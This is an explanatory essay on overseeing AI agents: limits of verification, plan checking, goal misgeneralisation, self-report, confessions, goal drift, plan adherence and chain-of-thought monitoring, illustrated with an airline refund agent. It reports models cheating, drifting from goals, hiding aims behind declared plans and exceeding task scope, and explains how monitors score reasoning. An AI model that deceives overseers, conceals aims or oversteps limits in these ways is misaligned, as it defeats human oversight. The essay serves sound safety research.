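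A cautious checker also needs a deadline. According to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the proof, considered a containment algorithm unusable because people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. If the checker refuses any program it hasn't proved safe within, say, ten seconds, the overseer knows that a program not approved by then has been refused. The checker would refuse the Goldbach program when time ran out, and an airline would lose nothing as a result.

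Other refusals cause more trouble. Suppose the airline's checker permits a cancellation only after a call confirms that nobody has flown any of the trip. An agent might instead notice that the first flight leaves next week and correctly conclude that nobody has flown yet. If the checker can't verify that inference, it refuses a harmless plan, and a human employee has to deal with the customer. A checker that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the practical question is how many harmless requests a given checker turns away, and we can't work that out from the theorems.

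*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, concludes that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is too strong if it means that no property can ever be guaranteed. A correct proof that a program never issues a refund above the fare completely guarantees that one property, at least if the computer runs the program as written. But no procedure can find such a proof, or a counterexample, for every program. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some impossibility theorems carry implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

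### Particular programs are often provable

A question about a class of programs is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program in the class. People can still often prove whether a particular program stops on a particular input. The T2 Temporal Prover could automatically prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish. This doesn't contradict Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, because T2 doesn't have to succeed on every routine that somebody might write.

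Even small programs can be very hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before stopping for a given number of internal states. The five-state champion writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever but hadn't proved it. An online collaboration completed the proofs in 2024 and confirmed the champion. Whether an arbitrary program halts is still undecidable, and five-state machines are far simpler than any AI system, so an overseer shouldn't expect to find a proof just because one may exist.

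Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can formally verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that this won't help with superintelligence, because a machine that works on epidemics, poverty or climate change can't operate under the same restrictions. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness, not part of the theorem, and it overlooks the option of restricting what the machine can affect without restricting what it can compute. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their paper, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, that "total containment" is impossible in principle. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on the foundations of safety.

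Some researchers still draw broad conclusions from the same theorems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. But an overseer may be able to prove the particular fact she needs about such a system, as with the agent whose refund calls never reach the booking system.

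### Decidable does not mean feasible

Real computers have finite memory, so a program that receives no further input and makes no random choices must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. An observer who keeps track of its states could therefore tell, in principle, whether it will stop. This makes the question decidable, but answering it may still take an impractical amount of computation.

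A plan with 20 yes-or-no branches, one after another, has 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million. A checker that examines a million paths per second would finish in about one second. With 100 branches there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a checker a million times faster would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Checking every path is a decidable problem for both plans, but it is feasible only for the first. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the two kinds of limit separately, with Rice's theorem under deduction and problems like checking the second plan under intractability.

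An overseer can avoid some infeasible searches by reasoning about the plan's structure. If the plan with 100 branches has only one cancellation step, and a check for flown legs always comes directly before it, then a single argument shows that none of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths cancels without checking first. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on how the plan is written, so overseers have good reason to ask for plans in a form that makes the important checks easy to find.

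### Building systems that stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that nobody can write a verifier for arbitrary AI systems, and propose designing systems to be verifiable from the start. They would start with a finite set of models and operations proved acceptable, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof.

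The paper's simplest example is an ordinary neural network. One pass through the network takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always finishes. A judge function J(i, o) returns 1 if the output o is acceptable for the input i and 0 otherwise. Whether the network's outputs are always acceptable is decidable, because a verifier could run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits and apply the judge to each result. For messages of 100 characters at 8 bits each, there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to check in practice.

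Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it occurs. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a substitute that the judge accepts. For the airline, the output could be a tool call, and the substitute could be a transfer to a human. The airline then needs one judgement per call, whereas verifying the agent in advance would require one for every message a customer could write. The airline also doesn't have to predict what the agent will propose.

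This guarantees only that every output satisfies the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Every input must also have an acceptable substitute output. A system handling a refund request can usually transfer the customer to a human, but an AI controlling an aircraft in flight can't simply decline to act.

Agents cause a further problem because they run the model in a loop, which may never finish even though each pass does. A judge that sees one output at a time could also approve two refunds that are each fine alone but together pay the customer twice. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. They say this makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned. If the airline stopped its agent after 30 tool calls, the twelve tools would still allow about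 2.4 × 10³² sequences, before counting the details of each call. Melo and colleagues want the number of possible states to be nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the number for a single megabit of memory. The faster of the two checkers above would need about 38,000 years to examine even 2⁸⁰ states.

Another proposal is to give the AI a utility function in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any reward. This works only if the AI maximises that function, so, unlike a counter in the surrounding software, it depends on the sort of knowledge about the AI's goals that the overseer lacked.

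The airline can enforce many rules on an agent that never stops. "Never cancel a trip that someone has started to fly" is a rule about each cancellation and what came before it. If a judge with access to the record checks every call before it takes effect, and each check finishes, the agent can serve customers for years without breaking the rule. A step limit is more useful for promises that something will happen, such as transferring every stranded customer to a human within ten calls.

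### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness gives Melo and colleagues only a local guarantee. The paper is a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He accepts that an overseer can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may be infeasible, as it would be for the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess. But he argues that an AI able to rewrite itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might become, and that no algorithm can decide whether such a guarantee holds.

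For this he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. First-order logic is a standard formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement that describes a completed run as a grid of times and tape cells. Some finite structure fits the description if and only if the machine stops.

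The preprint uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the theorems of Rice and Gödel, all of which are standard. Its claim that safety requires a verdict on all finite configurations comes from Gumbau Mezquita's definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires the ability to run any program and to modify itself without restriction. If an airline limited the agent's memory to a fixed size, the agent could reach only finitely many configurations, however often it rewrote itself. The question would then be decidable again, though answering it would probably be infeasible.

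His main theorem about self-modification represents an update as a rule Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). He considers the property that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide which programs have this property. The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem.

He then infers that even if an overseer knows the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, and an example in the preprint contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the update makes it return nothing for any input except 0. The new version is therefore never safe, and an overseer can always predict this, even though she can't always decide whether the current version is safe.

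Some other update rules do cause the trouble he describes. Suppose a program counts as safe if it returns 0 when given 0. Suppose also that the updated version, when given 0, first runs the old version on 1 and returns 0 only if that run halts. To predict whether the update is safe, an overseer would have to solve the halting problem for the old version, even if she knew that the old version was safe.

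She could handle such an update by keeping the old version in service until she has a proof about the new one. Gumbau Mezquita shows that a system which switches over before the check finishes will run unverified for some time, but the system can avoid this by waiting. He also discusses allowing the agent only a small set of changes, or requiring it to supply a proof of safety that a simple program can check. He treats these as sacrifices of generality or speed, which is fair. His theorems don't address how large those sacrifices would be in practice, and that question remains open.

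His conclusion that only narrow AI can keep a safety certificate depends heavily on how he defines "narrow" and "general". He counts a system as no longer general once it stops changing what it computes. But elsewhere in the preprint he defines the expressive power of general intelligence as the ability to run any program, and a universal Turing machine can do that while always computing the same function. A language model with fixed weights would also count as narrow under the first definition, however many kinds of work it could do.

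He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and therefore just as hard to verify. That would be true of a supervisor that had to work out everything the agent might do, but one that only checks a proof, or blocks refunds above the fare, can be much simpler than the agent.

Another of his results is more relevant to ordinary testing. If a checker looks only at how a system behaves on a finite set of inputs, some system will behave well on all of those and badly on others. The result is correct and fits with what Bellot and colleagues found about the limits of predicting an AI from its behaviour, but it doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code. For example, if a line of code caps every refund at the fare before paying it, an overseer can prove that no refund will exceed the fare, even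 for requests that nobody has tested.

### Asking about the plan instead of the agent

A declared plan is a much smaller object to check than the agent itself. The airline's agent may be able to write and run any program, and a customer may send it any message, but its cancellation plan has a handful of steps and one branch. The checker can ask "Does any path through these steps reach a cancellation without a check for flown legs?" instead of "Will this agent ever cancel a trip that someone has started to fly?" One of the plan's two paths ends in a refusal. The other reaches the cancellation without the check, so the supervisor can send the plan back.

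She doesn't have to try every possible booking time either. The plan treats all bookings made up to 24 hours ago alike, and all older ones alike, so she only needs to check two cases. Practical plan verifiers use more elaborate versions of this reasoning.

Checking a plan stays manageable only if the plan has a limited number of steps and specifies what each one does. A step such as "write a script to sort out the refund, then run it" brings back the problem of predicting an arbitrary program, because the supervisor can't know what the script will do until she sees it. "Keep trying until the customer is satisfied" sets no limit on the number of attempts, but "try at most five times" does. If a step tells the agent to use its judgement about whether to cancel, the plan leaves out the decision she wanted to check.

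The agent also has to follow the plan that was approved. If it skips a step or adds a tool call after approval, the supervisor's proof is about a different program from the one that runs. The airline can prevent this by having ordinary software carry out the approved steps, or by refusing any call that departs from them. If the agent has good reason to change course, perhaps because the booking system returns an error that the plan didn't allow for, it can declare a new plan. The old proof doesn't apply to the new plan, so the agent has to wait while the checker examines the new steps.

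## Whether models pursue the goals and follow the plans they state

Forecasts based on an agent's declared goal and proofs about its declared plan are useful only if the agent has that goal and follows that plan. Researchers who compare what models say with what they do often find a poor match.

### Why training may not produce the goal a developer wrote down

Developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network, so they score the model's behaviour during training and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training earn the same score, so scoring can't distinguish the intended goal from the other. The model may then competently pursue the unintended goal in situations that training didn't include, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

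In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles and monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end. In training, "get the coin" had predicted the agent's behaviour just as well as "run to the right". The agent made this mistake less often when the researchers also moved the coin in a few training levels, but developers can only prepare an agent in this way for differences between training and later use that they have thought of.

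An airline training an agent to handle refunds could run into the same problem. Suppose every customer in the training conversations who had already flown a leg had also booked weeks earlier. An agent that refused refunds on all bookings older than 24 hours would score perfectly without learning to check whether the customer had flown. It would then refund a customer who booked this morning and flew the first leg at noon.

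*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists goals that training might give Agent-3, an imagined future system. Agent-3 might adopt the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might instead aim for high scores, or for something that merely correlated with high scores during training. One reason to doubt that it would adopt the specified goals is that graders can't always tell whether a model is honest, so they may reward it for appearing honest. But pursuing the intended goal also earns high scores, and it isn't obvious why training would produce a proxy instead. Kokotajlo is very uncertain about which goals would result.

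He also considers a system that pursues different goals in different contexts, which a long record of good behaviour in tests might not reveal.

### What models can report about themselves

An overseer can ask a language model what it is trying to do, which wasn't possible with the CoinRun agent, and some evidence suggests that the answers can be informative. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Models that had learned to take risky options in economic decisions then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model that had learned to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. However, the researchers had deliberately trained these strong habits, and an overseer usually wants to know about behaviour that nobody intended.

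*Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models could learn to predict properties of their own hypothetical behaviour. They predicted it better than other models trained on the same data about them, which suggests that they were using information about themselves that the data didn't contain. Their confidence matched how often they were right, and their predictions changed when the researchers changed the models' behaviour.

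*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for models without such training. Across nine evaluations, the researchers measured how often models did things such as giving in to pushback, misusing a tool or lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between the predictions and the behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but the predictions still accounted for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

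The researchers then asked the models the same questions about capable AI agents in general, and the correlation was 0.28. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did. The models seemed to draw on a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with a bias towards flattering answers. More advanced models showed no detectable improvement specific to predicting their own behaviour.

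Fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record taught it to make some narrow predictions, which fits with *Looking Inward*. But the training also changed the behaviour the model was predicting, and the improvement didn't transfer broadly. An airline would need predictions about situations it hadn't thought to include in training. If it wants to know whether its agent would refund an ineligible customer who pleads, it will probably learn more by simulating 200 such customers than by asking the agent.

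A declared plan can require an especially difficult kind of self-prediction. In one task in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model is given an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and has to predict, without reasoning first, the probabilities it would assign to them after reasoning step by step. In a simpler task, it predicts only the first, second or third word of its own answer. An agent that lists its steps before working on a problem faces much the same difficulty as in the dilemma task, because it has to predict where its later reasoning will lead.

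### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its choices in concrete scenarios.

A model's behaviour can differ from its stated goals without any dishonesty. An airline's AI agent may say that it values both following the policy and treating customers kindly, and its behaviour may support both claims for hundreds of conversations. Then a customer who has flown one leg asks for a full refund because her father is in hospital. The agent never said which value would take priority in a conflict, so its supervisor couldn't have predicted the outcome from its statements, even if they were sincere.

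*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of the gap between a model's stated preferences and its behaviour also depends on how researchers ask about those preferences. A model asked to rank principles may answer differently when it has to choose between two actions. An overseer who wants a useful declaration should therefore ask about cases in which the agent's principles conflict, and then test the agent in some of them.

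### Training models to confess

Asking a model what it has just done may be easier than asking what it will do. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models' reports of what they have done more reliable. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a confession, a second output after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

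A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task therefore loses no reward in training by admitting it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences but gets the counts wrong, then admits in its confession that it did not meet the requirement.

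Across evaluations designed to induce misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all answers rather than of violations, so the proportion of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

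OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's main answers got better scores from this grader but worse ones from a stronger evaluator, so it was learning to cheat. An equally weak grader scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted to nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the grader. That seems plausible when the evidence is in the conversation, but it is less clear that honesty would remain easier for a much more capable model, or for claims the grader can't check.

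OpenAI found that most missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So a confession might reveal that the airline's agent knowingly skipped the check for flown legs, but it wouldn't reveal an error the agent was unaware of, such as miscalculating the hours since booking. OpenAI tested its own method at a limited scale and describes the result as a proof of concept.

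A confession also comes after the answer, when the airline may have already paid the refund. The airline could ask for a confession earlier by having the agent report whether its plan follows every rule. OpenAI doesn't report testing this use, and the check would still depend on the agent following the plan.

### Goal drift

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually depart from it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this by having language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed the agent towards the other goal, but never directly instructed it to change.

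The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, with and without this pressure. A fall in that share from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only one reduced drift significantly in every case. With this instruction, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

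Newer models do much better on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps.

The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Several continued in the wrong direction. When they reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally seemed to identify the correct goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal. An airline could create a similar situation by using a cheap agent to start conversations and a better one to finish them.

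In another experiment, the agents were instructed to minimise emissions for a while and then switch to maximising profits. The newer models again took over from GPT-4o-mini, ten steps after it should have switched. Most of them identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio, even though their instructions covered the whole budget. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. An overseer who asked most of these agents for their goal might well have received the right answer while most of the money was still in the wrong stocks.

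Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal after a takeover when the prompt said the budget included stocks it already held, but not when the prompt left this out. It may have been pursuing a reasonable interpretation of the shorter prompt.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, without sending the agent a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned first, but without reasoning it consistently failed to adopt the new goal, as did Qwen3-235B. An airline that edits its policy in the middle of a conversation therefore shouldn't assume that the agent will follow the new version. Starting a new conversation would at least remove the old behaviour from the agent's context.

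### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three ways of running an agent:

- **Flat ReAct:** The agent chooses one action at a time, looks at the result and continues, without declaring a plan.
- **Plan+ReAct:** The agent first chooses a type of plan and writes out its steps. It then works in the same way as before, with the plan in its context but nothing enforcing it.
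- **Planning-as-Routing:** The agent chooses a type of plan, and ordinary software sends the task to a program that controls execution according to that type.

They ran these on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 from WebArena, and 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest current systems. The researchers repeated the runs with three random seeds.

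A program then checked whether each Plan+ReAct agent had followed its plan. It dropped any text that didn't describe an action and matched the remaining steps to what the agent did. The agent passed only if every step that the program could score occurred in the declared order, though it could take any number of extra actions in between. These are the pass rates, with the average number of declared steps in brackets:

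| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% (6.2) | 23.7% (6.1) | 21.5% (7.6) |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% (4.8) | 36.1% (4.8) | 28.2% (5.7) |
| SWE-bench | 25.4% (4.6) | 23.5% (4.8) | 12.1% (5.6) |
| WebArena | 67.9% (5.1) | 42.2% (6.7) | 61.4% (5.6) |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but Gemma's figure on SWE-bench is 12.1%. The text also attributes the better results on WebArena to short plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but the table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7. The SWE-bench plans were mostly shorter than the WebArena plans, and the agents followed them less often, so plan length can't fully explain the difference.

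The checker is also far from perfect. Two people independently assessed 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.35. The checker's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The checker's percentages are therefore rough, partly because people disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan written in ordinary language.

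### Why long plans rarely survive intact

Within each benchmark, the agents were much less likely to complete longer plans in order. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek followed 39% of plans with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, 10% with eight to ten, and 6% with more than ten.

Even a fairly reliable agent would be less likely to follow a longer plan in full. If it follows each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it follows all n of them with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, the probability is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for a five-step plan and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% for a ten-step plan. To follow 90% of ten-step plans in full, the agent would need to follow about 99% of individual steps.

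We can also estimate the rate per step from the share of whole plans that an agent followed, using the middle of each length range. For DeepSeek on Mind2Web, this gives about 81%, 84% and 77% for the three groups of shorter plans, so a constant rate of around 80% fits reasonably well. Gemma's results on ALFWorld don't fit a constant rate. It followed 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven, which would mean that its rate per step fell from 86% to 63%. This may be because agents write longer plans for harder tasks, or because they pay less attention to the plan as the conversation grows.

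Assuming that steps fail independently can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent follows every step of its plan in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth. It follows 90% of steps on average and 90% of plans in full, whatever their length. An overseer who wants to forecast whole trajectories should measure how often the agent follows a whole plan, because agents with the same per-step rate can differ in how often they do so.

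### What changes when software enforces the plan

Planning-as-Routing uses software to control the order of execution. With a predefined plan, the agent must follow a fixed list of steps without replanning. With a sequential plan, the agent can revise the remaining steps after seeing each result. Hierarchical planning splits the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. Search produces up to four complete plans, executes each from a fresh start, and uses a judge to choose the best attempt.

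Oota and colleagues' main result is that DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% with Plan+ReAct to 92% with search plans. But the search figure counts only the best result from four types of plan, chosen in hindsight, and the agent averaged more than three attempts per task. With three attempts, no plan and the same judge, it succeeded on 53% of tasks, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain. An airline couldn't use this method on live bookings, because it can't cancel a customer's reservation in four different ways and keep the best result.

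The improvement was smaller when the software used the type of plan the agent had chosen. DeepSeek's success rate still rose from 48% to 72% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 42% on SWE-bench, but it fell from 47% to 46% on WebArena. The agents' choices of plan type suited individual tasks no better than a random reshuffling of the same choices would have, so these declarations, too, seem to have reflected general habits.

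The software keeps the steps in order by design, so the researchers didn't score these runs with the same checker. But the model didn't always finish the plan. With predefined plans, DeepSeek completed every step within its limit on 59% of ALFWorld tasks and 1% of SWE-bench tasks. It still fixed 37% of the SWE-bench bugs, many of them without completing the plan.

The quality of a plan also poorly predicted success. Another language model rated DeepSeek's Plan+ReAct plans on ALFWorld at an average of 2.84 out of 3 for quality, as high as in any other condition, but the agent completed fewer than half of the tasks. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on that task did not exceed 0.19 for any plan type.

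### Why agents depart from plans

Agents have similar difficulties with plans written by someone else. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix the code, and validate the fix. Other versions had parts removed, added or reordered.

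Their compliance score gives partial credit, unlike the all-or-nothing rule that Oota and colleagues used. It is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that first occur in the right order, and a measure that falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan. In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before looking for the relevant code, but otherwise kept to the order. If it added no other phases, its score would be (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91, whereas the all-or-nothing rule would count the run as a failure.

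Broad phases are also easier to recognise than steps in free-form plans. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by phase, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program (0.99 on a similar kappa scale). An overseer who wants to detect departures from a plan could therefore ask for plans made up of a few recognisable types of step.

Habits learned in training seem to explain many of the departures from the plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the agents still followed parts of the standard one. When they told the model Devstral-small to fix the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first. A plan may thus appear to control an agent that would have behaved in much the same way without it, and the developer may find this out only when she changes the plan.

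Plans may also lose influence as the conversation fills with files, error messages and earlier reasoning. To test this, the researchers repeated the plan every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 then followed it more closely, and all the models fixed more bugs. This supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the original problem came from the conversation's length.

Other departures from the plan were sensible responses to the task. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. In some runs, an agent that followed the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept failing because of it, while the same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that the model may have seen some of these fixes in training, so skipping the step isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

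### Using departures as a warning

An overseer who treats every departure from a plan as suspicious will mostly investigate agents that are adapting or making mistakes. Suppose that an agent conceals what it is doing in one run in 1,000, and that ordinary agents break 70% of their plans. An alert for every broken plan would produce about 700 alerts per 1,000 runs, at most one of which would involve concealment. Reducing unexplained departures to 1% of runs would cut this to about ten alerts, few enough for the overseer to read.

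Agents could get closer to this by declaring changes to their plans. The rubric in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives an agent full marks for adherence if it had to replan and then followed the revised plan exactly. If the airline did the same for revised plans approved by its checker, harmless adaptation would rarely trigger an alert, and an undeclared change would be more informative.

Incompetence needs a different response. In one of the ALFWorld runs, an agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. It heated the tomato, then repeatedly opened, closed and examined the microwave, and still hadn't reached the bin after 20 actions. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 runs after they removed the reproduction step from its plan. Neither case gives any reason to suspect a hidden aim. But the airline should still block the cancellation,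 because an agent that forgets to check for flown legs costs it as much as one that skips the check on purpose.

Departures from a plan don't reliably predict even ordinary failure. When given the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed it significantly more closely in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear relationship between following the plan and succeeding. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely when it failed, although that difference could easily be due to chance. An overseer would have to measure this relationship separately for each model before using it to predict failure.

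Concealment is harder to detect this way, because an agent with an undeclared aim has good reason to carry out every step it declared. The airline agent could look up the reservation, calculate the hours, open the records of twenty strangers, then cancel and refund as promised. It would pass Oota and colleagues' test, which allows extra actions. Liu and colleagues' score penalises extra actions, but it would also penalise GPT-5 mini for running a project's existing tests, which is usually good practice.

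Neither study examined whether an agent was hiding anything, and a list of actions often can't settle that question. An overseer might look for more evidence in the agent's written reasoning, if it faithfully reflects what produced the behaviour, or audit the model for hidden objectives. But she can object to the twenty lookups without knowing the agent's motive, because they weren't in the plan and the refund didn't require them.

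## Reading a model's written reasoning for what it intends to do

If the airline's agent writes out its reasoning before each tool call, its overseer can read that reasoning as well as the declared plan. The agent writes the plan for others to read, but it uses its chain of thought to work out what to do next, so the reasoning may mention things the plan leaves out.

Investigators have already relied on models' written reasoning. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an independent analysis of their actions. He wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). But Greenblatt already knew that something had gone wrong, whereas a monitor has to find the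 one bad run among thousands of ordinary ones.

### How a monitor scores reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second program, usually another language model, reads the agent's reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The airline would give its monitor the refund policy, the customer's messages, the tool calls with their results, and the agent's reasoning, along with instructions on what to flag. The monitor returns a score, say from 0 for harmless to 100 for a clear violation. An action-only monitor gets the same material without the reasoning.

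Suppose a customer mentions her bumpy outbound flight and asks for a full refund. The agent looks up the reservation, finds that she booked 20 hours ago, and cancels it. A monitor that sees only actions would have to notice the remark about the flight and work out that it makes the trip ineligible. If the agent wrote "she has already flown out, so the policy forbids this, but the system will accept it", a monitor that reads its reasoning would only have to recognise the stated violation.

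The reasoning may also show whether an agent misunderstood a limit or ignored it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran simulated cyber tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra often recognised the scope of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond it. AISI would have found it harder to rule out a misunderstanding if it had seen only the actions.

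The airline then needs a threshold, the score above which a person reviews the conversation. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and staff can review about 120. The airline could run the monitor on conversations that people have found harmless and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. That would mean about 100 false alarms a day. It would then run the monitor on test conversations with known violations and count how many exceed the same score. If 85% do, and 20 real violations occur in a day, staff would receive about 117 alerts, 17 of them real.

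A lower threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms. Any monitor can catch every violation by flagging every conversation, so a fair comparison between two monitors uses the same false-alarm rate for both. If the action-only monitor caught 60% of the known violations while also flagging 1% of harmless conversations, reading the reasoning would increase the share of violations the airline catches by 25 percentage points.

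Those figures are invented, but researchers have found a real advantage of this kind. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Reading the reasoning also generally worked better in a broader set of monitorability evaluations that OpenAI published in December 2025, and models that reasoned at greater length were usually easier to monitor.

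### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it generates. When a problem needs more sequential steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. The written reasoning is then part of the computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) builds on this argument. If a harmful action requires that much reasoning, a monitor reading the text should be able to find the steps that led to it.

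The argument covers only harm that requires difficult reasoning. An improper refund takes one tool call and little reasoning, so the agent could pay it without writing anything relevant. On easy tasks, the written reasoning may also be a justification that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

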